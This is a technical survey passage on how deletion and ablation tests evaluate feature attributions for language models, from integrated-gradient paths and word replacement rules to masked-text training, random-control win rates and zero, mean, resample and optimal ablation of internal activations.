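Gradient methods never delete anything, but they have their own version of the problem. A derivative describes what happens after a tiny step away from a word's embedding, and no text can take that step. Integrated gradients take many larger ones. With $F$ for the model's output, $x$ for the embeddings of the text and $x'$ for a baseline, such as the embedding of a padding token repeated at every position, the score of coordinate $i$ is

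$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The halfway point of this path is a dimmer photograph when the input is an image, but when the input is text, it is a row of vectors halfway between the embeddings of words and padding. Most of these vectors are not close to any word's embedding. Sanyal and Ren (2021) argue in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* that gradients at such points are poor evidence about a model that has only received the embeddings of real tokens.

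Their alternative replaces the straight line with a path that stays near words:

1. Among the nearest neighbours of the current word in the embedding table, choose an "anchor" word that needs little adjustment to fit a steady path toward the baseline.
2. Adjust any coordinate of the anchor that does not lie between the original word and the baseline.
3. Use the adjusted point as the next step of the path, and repeat from the anchor.

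The second step keeps the sum of gradients a valid approximation of the integral, but it also means that the points are near words without being words. On short film reviews and DistilBERT, a small language model, one variant of the method reduced the average distance to the nearest word from 0.344 to 0.229 and raised comprehensiveness from 0.248 to 0.310. Sanyal and Ren report an improvement in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. In the ninth, RoBERTa on longer reviews, the same variant reduced the distance from 0.708 to 0.484, but comprehensiveness fell from 0.226 to 0.198. So moving the path closer to real words doesn't reliably improve the ranking's score on the deletion test.

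The new path also lost some accuracy. The scores of integrated gradients should add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the total difference they explain. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, found that the scores from Sanyal and Ren's path missed this total by a median of 110 percent for one model on long film reviews. They spaced points evenly along the straight line and looked for a word near each one, which reduced the error to 15 percent. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) addresses another oddity of the original path, which fades all the words at once, by moving one word toward the baseline and leaving the rest of the sentence intact.

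### Replacement rules for text

Researchers have tried most of the obvious ways to take a word out of a text:

| Rule | What the model receives | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delete the word | A shorter text | Positions, grammar and sometimes meaning change |
| Insert a special token | A mask, padding or end-of-text token in the word's place | Many models have no mask token, and the other tokens have functions of their own |
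| Set the embedding to zero | A vector of zeros in the word's place | No word has this vector |
| Mask the attention | The same positions, but no other token can read the word | The text has an invisible gap |
| Substitute another word | A fluent text | The substitute may preserve the meaning or add a new one |
| Average over substitutes | Many fluent texts, one at a time | The cost is high, and predictable words score close to zero |

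The mask token is arguably the most neutral replacement in models such as BERT, which learned language by filling in masked words. Sinha Roy and Kundu gave a sentiment classifier inputs that consisted only of mask tokens or only of padding. A neutral input should give an output near zero. With 50 tokens, the output was 0.08 for masks and 0.69 for padding. Models that write text from left to right usually have no mask token. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) therefore used the end-of-sequence token for GPT-2, an early model of this kind, and *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) did the same for newer ones. However, this token is hardly neutral in the middle of a prompt, because it signals that the text has ended.

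Replacing words produces more natural texts than deleting them. *ReAGent* (2024) uses RoBERTa to propose replacements that fit the context. But RoBERTa may well replace "superb" with "excellent", which leaves the word's information in the text.

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid relying on any single substitute. Let $p$ be the prompt, $r$ the model's response, $p_{-i}$ the prompt with token $i$ unknown, and $p_{i \to v}$ the prompt with the vocabulary entry $v$ in that place. The score of token $i$ is

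$$A_i = \log\frac{\Pr(r \mid p)}{\sum_v \Pr(r \mid p_{i \to v})\,\Pr(v \mid p_{-i})}$$

The denominator is the probability of the response averaged over every token $v$ that could fill the gap, weighted by each token's probability, $\Pr(v \mid p_{-i})$. A left-to-right model doesn't directly output this probability, which depends on the words after the gap as well as those before it. Bayes' rule gives it as the probability of $v$ given the earlier words times the probability of the later words given $v$ and the earlier words, rescaled so that the results for all tokens sum to one.

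This is probably the most principled definition of a missing word on the list, but taken literally, it requires a calculation for every entry in the vocabulary. The original token is also one of the substitutes, so if the context makes it almost certain, the average barely differs from the original probability. In "the first president of the United States", the word "States" would score close to zero even if the model relied on it heavily.

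### Soft perturbation

All of these rules treat a word as either present or absent. If two attributions select the same top words, they get the same score, however differently they weight those words. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, instead weaken every word in proportion to its importance, which they hoped would also damage the text less. They scale the attributions $a_i$ to lie between 0 and 1 and multiply each embedding, element by element, by a random vector of zeros and ones:

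$$\mathbf{x}'_i = \mathbf{x}_i \odot \mathbf{e}_i, \qquad \mathbf{e}_i \sim \text{Bernoulli}(q)$$

For soft sufficiency, $q = a_i$, so a word with an attribution of 0.8 keeps about 80 percent of the numbers in its embedding. For soft comprehensiveness, $q = 1 - a_i$, so the same word keeps about 20 percent. The score is the resulting change in the model's confidence, scaled by the change that an all-zero input causes.

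Zhao and Aletras measured how often the old and new metrics gave a real attribution a better score than a random one. Soft comprehensiveness did so in 52.9 percent of cases, compared with 39.4 percent for ordinary comprehensiveness. For sufficiency, the figures were 46.2 percent for the soft version and 34.9 percent for the ordinary one. The soft versions did better, but chance alone would give 50 percent. Either the metrics are bad at distinguishing good attributions from random ones, or the attributions were hardly better than random. The experiment can't show which explanation is correct.

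Other researchers adopted the soft scores anyway. *ReAGent* applied them to generated text, *Noiser* (2025) used their sum as its measure of faithfulness, and *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) used them to look for differences in explanation quality between genders.

Huang and Chan then noticed that the attribution also determines how much of the text survives. A method that gives every word a high value keeps most of the text in the sufficiency test, and this alone raises its score. When they tested Llama, a language model from Meta, on film reviews, random attributions kept 80 words on average, while DeepLIFT, an established attribution method, kept 20. Random attributions ranked second of eight on soft sufficiency with 0.132, behind only Huang and Chan's own method, which scored 0.138 and kept 62 words.

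Their correction raises every attribution $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that each method retains the same expected fraction $\pi$ of the $m$ words:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Suppose four words have attributions of 0.64, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. Their average is 0.25, so the test retains one of the four words on average. With $\alpha = 1/2$, the attributions become 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Their ranking is unchanged, but the test now retains 1.8 words on average. Huang and Chan repeat this for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the curve.

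After the correction, random attributions had the lowest average sufficiency on both language models tested, as they should. On comprehensiveness, however, they still beat several real methods on average, and on short film reviews they ranked first for one model and second for the other. The unequal amounts of text were therefore only part of the problem.

The perturbation in this version is also less soft than its name suggests, because Huang and Chan keep or erase a word's whole embedding, whereas Zhao and Aletras erased individual numbers within it. Each altered input is therefore an ordinary text with some words blanked out, and the result is gradual only because Huang and Chan average over 15 such texts.

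### Comparing one model with another

Researchers also use deletion scores to argue that one model is easier to explain than another. Edin and colleagues show with two very small models why this can go wrong:

$$f_1 = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4 \qquad\qquad f_2 = 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$$

With all four features present, both models output 1, and the coefficients are the correct attributions. Deleting features in the correct order lowers $f_1$ by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. It lowers $f_2$ by 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. Both explanations are correct, but the second scores better because $f_2$ depends mostly on one feature.

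The best score that any explanation can reach also depends on how features combine. When either of two words is enough for the prediction, like "wonderful" and "superb", deleting the first one changes nothing, which lowers the best possible score. That score is high when the model needs both words, because the first deletion causes the whole drop in the model's output. In two further examples by Edin and colleagues, these limits are 0.6 and 0.925 respectively.

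They propose to place each score between the lowest and highest AOPC that any order of deletion can produce for the same model and text:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}{\text{AOPC}_{\max} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

A text of $N$ tokens has $N!$ possible orders, so for longer texts the paper uses beam search, which builds the orders step by step and keeps only the most promising few. With five orders kept at each step, a 512-token text took about ten minutes on BERT. A dataset of news articles needed 1,000 orders kept at each step.

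On short reviews from the website Yelp, the highest possible AOPC was about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 is close to the maximum for the first model and mediocre for the second. Normalizing changed the ranking of models much more than the ranking of attribution methods within a model. On the news articles, the rank correlation between comprehensiveness before and after normalization was 0.25 for models and 0.90 for methods. Earlier comparisons of attribution methods on a single model are therefore mostly still valid. Conclusions from comparing different models are now doubtful, and Edin and colleagues found eleven papers at leading venues that had made such comparisons.

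Normalization makes the scores comparable, but its minimum and maximum both come from the same deletion test. The maximum may come from an order of deletion that changes the model's output because the remaining text is especially strange. People can also manipulate the scores deliberately. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a procedure that detects inputs with missing words and changes the model's output only on those. On the clinical trial reports, it raised the comprehensiveness of random explanations from 0.05 to 0.65 without changing the classifier's performance on complete texts.

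### From a class to a generated answer

A sentiment classifier has one probability to watch, but a language model has one for every token of its answer. The usual solution is to let the model answer the complete prompt once, keep that answer fixed, and measure how likely the model finds it after each deletion. The likelihood of a whole answer is a product of token probabilities, so it shrinks with length. A hundred tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give a product of about 0.00003. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, therefore use the geometric mean over the $n$ tokens of the answer $y$, which in this example is 0.9:

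$$f(X) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p\,(y_t \mid X, y_{<t})\right)$$

Here $X$ is the damaged prompt and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the original answer before token $t$. The score can fall even when the model would have given the same answer in different words. It can also stay high because the model can use the earlier part of the answer instead of the prompt. For example, if the answer begins by saying that Dallas is in Texas, the model can predict "Austin" from those words even after the test has deleted "Dallas" from the question.

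Walker and Ewetz had already built an attribution method around this kind of indirect influence. Earlier methods added up the direct effect of each prompt token on the answer. Walker and Ewetz also measure how much each generated token depends on the ones before it, and collect all these direct effects in a matrix $A$, whose rows they scale to sum to one. The total influence along paths of every length is

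$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. "Dallas" now gets credit for "Austin" by way of "Texas".

In a deletion test, they replaced the sentences of a prompt with end-of-sequence tokens, highest-ranked first, and recorded the probability of the original output after each step. They tested versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 on arithmetic problems, multi-step questions, and requests to repeat facts from a list. For five ways of computing the direct effects, they compared the usual sum with the version that includes indirect paths. The indirect version had the smaller area under the deletion curve, or under a related one, in all 80 comparisons in their main results. On the multi-step questions with Qwen 3, including indirect paths reduced the area from 0.305 to 0.230 when the direct effects were computed by removing sentences.

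That way of computing direct effects has an advantage because it replaces sentences with the same end-of-sequence tokens as the test. Both versions share this advantage, so it doesn't explain the gain from indirect paths. Walker and Ewetz also inserted irrelevant sentences into the arithmetic problems, so they knew which sentences mattered. The indirect version did better in 17 of 20 comparisons on these problems. In one comparison where it did worse, with integrated gradients on the larger Llama model, the attribution covered slightly fewer of the relevant sentences even though its deletion curve had improved, which gives more reason for caution about the deletion results.

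Deletion curves remain the usual test in late 2026. Yuan and colleagues ranked the image patches and words in prompts for models that process both, and reported deletion and insertion scores on six visual reasoning benchmarks. When they ranked patches and words together, their method, VTRACE, reduced the area under the deletion curve by 18.0 percent and increased the area under the insertion curve by 7.1 percent. One step of VTRACE measures how much the likelihood of the response falls without the image or without the text, and rescales the scores of the image patches to match. This step tunes VTRACE to nearly the same quantity that the test measures. But the rescaling cannot change the order of the patches among themselves, and VTRACE also had the smallest area under the deletion curve on the MMStar benchmark when the test deleted only image patches, at 0.352 compared with 0.384 for the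 next best method.

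## Masked texts the model was never trained on

A film review with a fifth of its words missing is an unfamiliar input to a language model, much as a photograph with grey squares on it is to an image model. Most deletion tests on text still run the original model on such inputs and accept the result without accounting for this. Hooker and colleagues had warned image researchers against doing so, because a fall in accuracy may come from the damage to the input rather than the lost information. It is not obvious whether the same warning applies to a single language model and a single text.

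### One model and one text

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that the usual form of the warning is mistaken. Suppose a researcher replaces three words of a review with mask tokens and the model's confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.4. The replacement unambiguously caused the fall, because nothing else changed. A model trained on masked reviews might have responded differently, but it would be a different model because its training data would be different.

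This seems right, and it gives the plain deletion test a clear meaning, since the score measures what this model does when someone makes this particular replacement. But few people read an importance score that way. Hase and colleagues suggest that people expect it to reflect what the model has learned to treat as evidence for or against an answer. On unfamiliar inputs, training constrains the output much less than on familiar ones, so more depends on the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples, and on the model's prior, meaning the leanings it has before it sees any data. People don't expect an explanation to reflect these influences, and Hase and colleagues call explanations that do "socially misaligned", a term from Jacovi and Goldberg.

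Their example is a BERT model that classifies the sentiment of single words and has learned from a sentiment dictionary. To score the word $w$ in an input, the test replaces it with a mask token. Every altered input is then the same lone mask, and the importance of the word is

$$f_{\hat{y}}(w) - f_{\hat{y}}(\text{mask})$$

where $f_{\hat{y}}$ is the probability of the model's original answer. The dictionary contains no masks, so the model cannot have learned the second term from it. Suppose that two training runs both give "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive and "dreadful" a 0.95 probability of being negative (these numbers are invented). If the first model rates a mask as 0.5 positive, both words score 0.45. If the second happens to rate it as 0.9 positive, "superb" scores 0.05 and "dreadful" 0.85. The models agree on both words, but the second appears to depend almost entirely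 on negative ones.

The second model does treat a mask as a positive word, so its scores are accurate. The argument is therefore more about how people interpret the scores than about whether the scores match the computation. Still, people's interpretation can be very far from what the scores measure. On film reviews, the manipulated classifier from *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the explanations.

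### Confidence in meaningless remnants

Models can behave strangely on shortened texts even when nobody has manipulated them. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) used input reduction, which repeatedly removes the least important word as long as the model's answer stays the same. They applied it to reading comprehension, questions about images, and entailment, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. They shortened only the question or, for entailment, the second sentence, and left the passage, image or first sentence intact.

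One passage describes how Nikola Tesla used $100,000 from John Jacob Astor IV to fund experiments in Colorado Springs. The question was "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" After input reduction cut this to the single word "did", the model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. As a rationale, "did" therefore has a sufficiency of −0.13, which is better than the score of zero for the whole question.

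Remnants averaged between 1.5 and 2.3 words across the three tasks. Crowd workers answering the reading questions scored 81 on the originals and 32 on the remnants. Feng and colleagues also showed people a remnant next to a version of the same length with random words removed, and people preferred each about equally often.

Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, since training never teaches the model to have low confidence on nonsense. Some of the confidence may be justified, though, because the model still had the passage. If only one phrase in the passage looks like a likely answer, the model hardly needs the question. Either way, a good sufficiency score for "did" is little evidence that the model relied on "did" when given the full question.

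The order of removal was also odd. For a passage about where two football teams practised, the question was "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The first word removed was "Broncos", even though the question doesn't identify a team without it. Feng and colleagues consider this a fault in the model rather than the attribution, which correctly gave a low score to a word the model was neglecting.

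Attributions can also change abruptly as words are deleted. In a question about a company that won a free advertisement, removing one supposedly unimportant word moved "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important. A ranking computed once, on the complete text, may therefore poorly reflect which words matter in the shortened texts that the deletion test uses.

### Retraining after every removal

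Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, brought ROAR, the remove-and-retrain test, from images to text, and changed it so that the ranking is recomputed along the way:

1. Train a model and compute the importance of every token in every text.
2. Replace the most important tenth of the tokens with mask tokens, which preserves the length of the text.
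3. Train a new model on the masked texts and measure its performance.
4. Compute the importance again with the new model, mask another tenth, and repeat.

The recursion is meant to handle redundant features, which plain ROAR can miss. If plain ROAR masks "great" in "The movie is great. I really liked it", the retrained model can still get the answer from "liked". In the recursive version, the retrained model's attribution should mark "liked", and the next round masks it. On Hooker and colleagues' artificial data, with features ranked by a linear model's weights, recursive ROAR matched the known correct result and plain ROAR did not.

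Madsen, Meade and colleagues summarize a whole run in one number. Let $p(r)$ be performance after masking a fraction $r$ of the tokens by importance, and $b(r)$ performance after masking the same fraction at random. The score is the area between the two curves, divided by the largest area that would be possible if performance fell to its minimum immediately:

$$\text{RACU} = \frac{\int_0^1 \bigl(b(r) - p(r)\bigr)\,dr}{\int_0^1 \bigl(b(r) - b(1)\bigr)\,dr}$$

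With RoBERTa, plain gradients beat random masking on all eight datasets, with scores from 18 to 64 percent, whereas in the ImageNet experiments they had done worse than random. Part of this difference comes from the version of the gradient used here, which ranks tokens by magnitude and ignores sign. A similar change had lifted the basic methods slightly above chance on images too. No attribution method was best on every dataset. Integrated gradients scored 57 percent on entailment but −28 percent on one set of artificial reasoning problems, where plain gradients scored 34 percent.

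When a model is retrained on masked text, the choice of which words to mask can reveal the label, just as the shape of the masked region can in images. If the test masks "bad" in negative reviews because it supports the negative label, but leaves it in positive ones, any "bad" that remains is a sign of a positive review. Madsen, Meade and colleagues argue that such leaks can make an attribution look less faithful than it is, but never more faithful.

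The computing time is manageable for small models. On film reviews with RoBERTa-base (125 million parameters), the computation took 10 minutes for gradients and 2 hours 10 minutes for integrated gradients. But like ROAR on images, the recursive version tests retrained models rather than the original, so the final score describes an attribution method on a given architecture and task, not one explanation of one model.

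### Training on masked texts

Researchers can include masked texts in a model's training and then run the ordinary deletion test on that same model. Hase and colleagues first measured how much different ways of replacing words lower the accuracy of models without such training. They removed the same randomly chosen words in five ways, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the replacement. Mask tokens and attention masking lowered accuracy least. Setting embeddings to zero lowered it by up to 10 points more than mask tokens did.

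Averaging over substitutes from another language model was often more than 10 points worse than the best rule, which is surprising for a method that produces fluent text. Accuracy may be a poor measure of unfamiliarity here, because a fluent substitute can be familiar to the model and still point to the wrong answer.

Their fix, Counterfactual Training, adds a masked copy of each text in a training batch to that batch, with the original label. The copy keeps a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent of the words. Accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. Accuracy on masked texts rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between replacement rules almost disappeared.

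The explanation scores also changed a lot. Hase and colleagues included a method called random search, which tries many random sets of words and keeps the one with the best score. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, its comprehensiveness was 55.8 points for ordinary models and 31.6 for models trained on masked texts. They attribute the difference to the ordinary models' unfamiliarity with masks, which makes it easier to find words whose removal sends the confidence to 0 or 1. That probably explains much of the difference, but training with missing words also encourages a model to use several clues at once, so the retrained models may really depend less on any small set of words.

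Random search also beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. Random search samples explanations and keeps the one that scores best on sufficiency, which is also what the test measures, so losing to it counts less against LIME than losing to a random explanation would.

Feng and colleagues had proposed nearly the opposite, fine-tuning their models to be as uncertain as possible on the remnants left by input reduction while still answering complete questions correctly. Accuracy hardly changed, and the average remnant of a reading question grew from 2.3 words to 5.0. Their method assumes that the remnants contain no usable evidence. Counterfactual Training doesn't need this assumption, because a model trained on many masked texts with their true labels can learn how likely each label is given the remaining words, and should be unsure when those words are uninformative.

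Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extended this training to every amount of masking. They left half of each batch intact. For each text in the other half, they drew a masking rate between 0 and 100 percent and masked that share of the tokens at random. RoBERTa models trained this way lost no accuracy on 16 datasets. However, training took up to about twice as many passes through the data and sometimes failed to converge on two sets of artificial problems.

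They also checked whether the masked texts had become familiar to the model. For each internal activation, they recorded the range of values on randomly masked validation texts, then tested statistically whether texts masked according to an explanation produced unusual values. These texts often did so after ordinary fine-tuning but almost never after masked fine-tuning. Such a test can miss a real problem, but most users of deletion tests do not check for unfamiliar inputs at all.

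In the deletion test that followed, attribution methods that mask words scored higher than gradients. On short film reviews, masking one word at a time scored 55 percent and gradients 40 percent when both ignored the sign of the effect. Some of this advantage probably comes from using the same operation as the test. However, the deletion test evaluates the model that people would deploy, while retraining evaluates a different one.

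Zheng and colleagues, whose F-Fidelity method fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on random masks, doubt that text needs such corrections. When they repeated their check with deliberately degraded explanations on film reviews and yes-or-no questions, plain deletion ranked the explanations almost perfectly by how degraded they were, and F-Fidelity did not improve on it. They recommend measuring a model's accuracy as random words are removed and using plain deletion if accuracy falls only slightly.

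This result is compatible with the large changes that Hase and colleagues found, because a test that inflates the score of every explanation of a model can still rank a good explanation above a noisy copy of it. Comparing two attribution methods is harder, because they may remove different kinds of words and so damage the text in different ways.

Training a model on masked texts also doesn't stop an explanation method from hiding the answer in its choice of words, for instance by highlighting a full stop in every positive review and a comma in every negative one. EVAL-X, a separate evaluator trained on randomly masked texts, was supposed to catch such methods, but *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* describes two simple encodings that get optimal scores from it.

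### Repairs for large generative models

Nearly all of this work used small classifiers. The repairs differ in how well they carry over to large models that write text:

| Repair | Cost | Model that takes the test | Feasible for large generative models? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrain after each removal | About ten training runs per attribution method | A series of new models | Hardly ever |
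| Include masked texts in training | One training run, up to twice as long | The deployed model | Only if the developer plans for it |
| Fine-tune a copy for the test | One extra training run per task | A close relative of the deployed model | Sometimes, with access to the weights |
| Fill the gaps with other text | No training, but more runs of the model | The deployed model | Yes |

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar note that their method relies on models trained to fill in masked words before fine-tuning, so it doesn't transfer directly to models that write from left to right. They suggest training such a model further on inputs that contain masks, or stating in the prompt of an instruction-following model that some words are redacted. Prompting would take far less compute, but the model's response would then also depend on how it interprets the instruction.

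A large model can be trained with masks from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters from Guide Labs. It is a diffusion language model, which learns to restore texts in which each token has been masked with probability $t$. Because $t$ varies from 0 to 1 during training, the texts have anything from none to all of their tokens masked, and the model learns to treat a mask as missing information. Its average benchmark performance is within about 10 percent of similar-sized open models trained on 2 to 16 times as much compute. This is good evidence that a large model can be made familiar with masks without a large loss in performance, but it doesn't help someone who needs to explain an existing model.

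Large models pose two more problems that training on masked texts would not solve. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that these models may rely on background knowledge instead of the text. If a prompt contains the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and asks where the tower is, the model can give the same answer without the sentence, and a deletion test will then give a lower score to any explanation that highlights the sentence. The model may also refuse to answer an unnatural prompt, which changes the output for a reason unrelated to the missing words.

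The remaining option is to fill the gaps with text that looks more normal. A second language model can write the fillers, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that someone then has to validate that model too. Taking the fillers from other texts in the same dataset takes less work.

### Fifty random explanations

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, combine such fillers with a much more thorough random control. Their test keeps the top 20 percent of tokens according to an attribution and either deletes the rest or replaces them with tokens from other examples. Let $s(x)$ be the model's score for its answer on the full text, $s(x^r)$ the score when only the rationale $r$ survives, and $s(\emptyset)$ the score when the text is empty. The share of the signal that the rationale preserves is

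$$\text{NSR}(r) = \frac{s(x^r) - s(\emptyset)}{s(x) - s(\emptyset)}$$

They then compute the same quantity for 50 random token sets of the same size. The win rate is the percentage of random sets that the real explanation beats. They call an explanation faithful if its win rate is above 60 percent, weakly faithful from 55 to 60 percent, near-random from 50 to 55 percent, and "anti-faithful" below 50 percent.

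Basu and Chakraborty give the example of "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", which a model rates as positive with a score of 0.78. An empty text scores 0.50. The attribution highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive". When the test deletes all the other words, the score is 0.72, so the two words preserve (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 79 percent, of the signal, and they beat 46 of the 50 random sets. When the test uses fillers instead, the text becomes "gorgeous a seductive an" and the score is 0.61. The same two words then preserve only 39 percent of the signal and beat 68 percent of the random sets. Basu and Chakraborty downgrade the verdict from faithful to weakly faithful, although 68 percent is still above their threshold for faithful.

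The full experiment covered seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral. The four English tasks were short and long film reviews, entailment and news topics, with 500 examples each. For attention-based explanations, which take a token's importance from the attention it receives, switching between deletion and fillers moved the win rate across the 55 percent line in 5 of 28 combinations of model and task. The largest change was for Llama 3.2 on entailment, where the win rate was 86.4 percent with deletion and 42.6 percent with fillers. Gradient explanations for the same model and task stayed above 83 percent under both rules, so attention scored slightly higher than gradients with deletion but far lower with fillers.

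That case is unusual. In half of the 28 combinations, the two win rates differed by less than 3 points, and 23 of the 28 stayed on the same side of the line. The wording of the prompt can matter more. Attention's win rate ranged from 43 to 73 percent across five prompts asking GPT-2 for the sentiment of short reviews. The gap between the two replacement rules also persisted in some of the six other languages tested. For DeepSeek on German reviews, the win rate fell from 43 percent with deletion to 12 percent with fillers.

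With deletion, explanations did worse than random in 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and attribution method. Fourteen of these were gradient explanations. In several reviews, gradients ranked the opening "a" above words like "gorgeous" and "tender". But half of the 18 win rates were between 45 and 50 percent, and Basu and Chakraborty's confidence intervals are about plus or minus two to six points, so it would be safer to call those nine no better than random. The other nine are more worrying, especially GPT-2's gradients on entailment, which beat random only 29.5 percent of the time.

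Basu and Chakraborty also compared their verdicts with ERASER's on 120 combinations of model, task and metric, this time removing whole steps from the written reasoning of large models. The verdicts differed in 53 combinations, and in 49 of those only ERASER's was positive. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on sentiment, comprehensiveness was 0.86 because removing almost anything had a large effect, but the explanation scored higher than only 20 percent of the random ones.

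The comparison is a little unfair to ERASER, because Basu and Chakraborty chose the threshold of 0.5 for a "positive" comprehensiveness score themselves. Random controls were also not new, since DeYoung and colleagues had reported scores for random rankings. Using 50 random sets for each explanation is still an improvement, because it shows how much random explanations vary and allows a significance test.

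Random sets undergo the same replacement as the real explanation, so much of the general damage cancels out, though perhaps not all. An attribution that selects neighbouring words leaves a readable phrase, while random selection mostly leaves scattered words, much like the difference between solid rectangles and scattered pixels in images. The win rate also depends on how an unmodified model responds to unfamiliar text. Basu and Chakraborty accept this because they want to audit the model as deployed, whereas F-Fidelity tests a version trained to handle missing input.

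A third option, replacing words with mask tokens, was unusable. When the test on GPT-2 used unknown-word or padding tokens as masks, attention's win rate on short reviews fell from 60 percent to about 13 percent. One possible reason is that GPT-2 gave nearly the same output whichever words remained, which would lower the win rate because ties count as losses.

A filler word taken from another review can itself be evidence for a label, so Basu and Chakraborty exclude words that indicate one. Their list for news topics blocked nothing, and 18 topic words remained available. They estimate that such words make up less than 0.2 percent of the fillers, and win rates on affected and clean examples differed by a statistically insignificant 3 points. A more basic limit is that the rule preserves the text's length and uses real words but ignores grammar, so phrases like "gorgeous a seductive an" still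 aren't ordinary English. Length seems to matter most in long reviews, where deletion leaves only a fifth of the text. In those reviews, Llama 3.2's attention won 71 percent of the time with deletion and 92 percent with fillers.

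## Ablating parts of a language model's internal computation

Deleting words from a prompt shows which words matter to the answer, but not which parts of the model produce it. To find those parts, researchers instead give the model the complete text and overwrite one of its activations, such as the output of a single attention head. If the answer gets much worse, that head presumably contributed to it.

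Many of these experiments use sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes this one with "Mary". Researchers call the task indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". A simple way to solve it is to detect that "John" occurs twice and output the other name.

An activation needs a replacement rule just as a pixel does, because later layers need a vector of numbers in that place.

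### Zero, noise, mean and resample ablation

Setting a head's output to zero can give later blocks values that no text would produce, even though it seems a natural way to remove the head, which then adds nothing to the residual stream. In an invented example, an activation always lies between 9 and 11, and a later block subtracts 10 before using it. The block normally works with numbers between −1 and 1, but after zero ablation it gets −10. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that zero ablation gave noisy results, perhaps for this reason.

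Mean ablation replaces an activation with its average over a set of reference texts. In the example, that average is 10. This removes information that varies between the texts but keeps what they have in common. If every reference text mentions some name twice, the average still contains the information that a name occurs twice.

Resample ablation replaces a component's activation with its activation on another text, chosen at random. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 proposal for testing explanations, recommends this method because people who call a component unimportant usually mean that its output contains nothing about the current text that the task needs. They rarely mean that the model would work with any numbers in its place. Resampling tests the usual claim fairly directly, since the replacement is an ordinary value unrelated to the current text.

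Noise ablation adds random numbers, usually to the embeddings of the key words. How much information it removes depends on the amount of noise. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the model can still find the right answer with slightly less noise than a well-known study of factual recall used.

| Ablation | Replacement | Removes | Keeps or adds |
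| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | Zeros | Everything, including constants that later layers rely on | Keeps nothing |
| Noise | The original plus random numbers | An uncertain share of the information | Keeps the rest |
| Mean | The average over reference texts | Whatever varies between those texts | Keeps what they share |
| Resample | The value from another text | The connection to the current text | Keeps what the texts share and adds details of the other text |

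### Optimal ablation

The last entry in the table is a drawback of resampling. If the replacement comes from a sentence about Alice, later heads may receive evidence for "Alice", and the answer can get worse even if the original activation contained nothing useful. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this "spoofing" and distinguish it from deletion, the loss of information the model needed. A measure of importance should include only the effect of deletion.

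They therefore look for the constant that does the least damage. Let $M(X)$ be the model's output on the text $X$, $M_A(X, a)$ its output when component $A$ has the value $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ a measure of the distance between the two outputs. The replacement is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_X\, \mathcal{L}\bigl(M_A(X, a),\, M(X)\bigr)$$

No replacement that ignores the current text can have a lower expected loss than the best constant. Resampling, for example, amounts to drawing a constant at random, so its expected loss is an average over many constants, which cannot be lower than the minimum. The best constant also contains no information about the individual text. Li and Janson conclude that if another ablation does more damage, the extra damage must come from spoofing.

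In practice, optimal ablation starts from the mean and improves it by gradient descent. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, allows up to 1,000 steps. On the Mary-and-John sentences, the loss from optimal ablation of the median head or feed-forward block was 33.0 percent of the loss from mean ablation, 17.7 percent of that from resampling and 11.1 percent of that from zero ablation. Most of the loss that older ablations measured therefore came from the replacement, as Hooker and colleagues suspected of grey pixels. Unlike ROAR, optimal ablation does not change the network's weights, so it still tests the original model.

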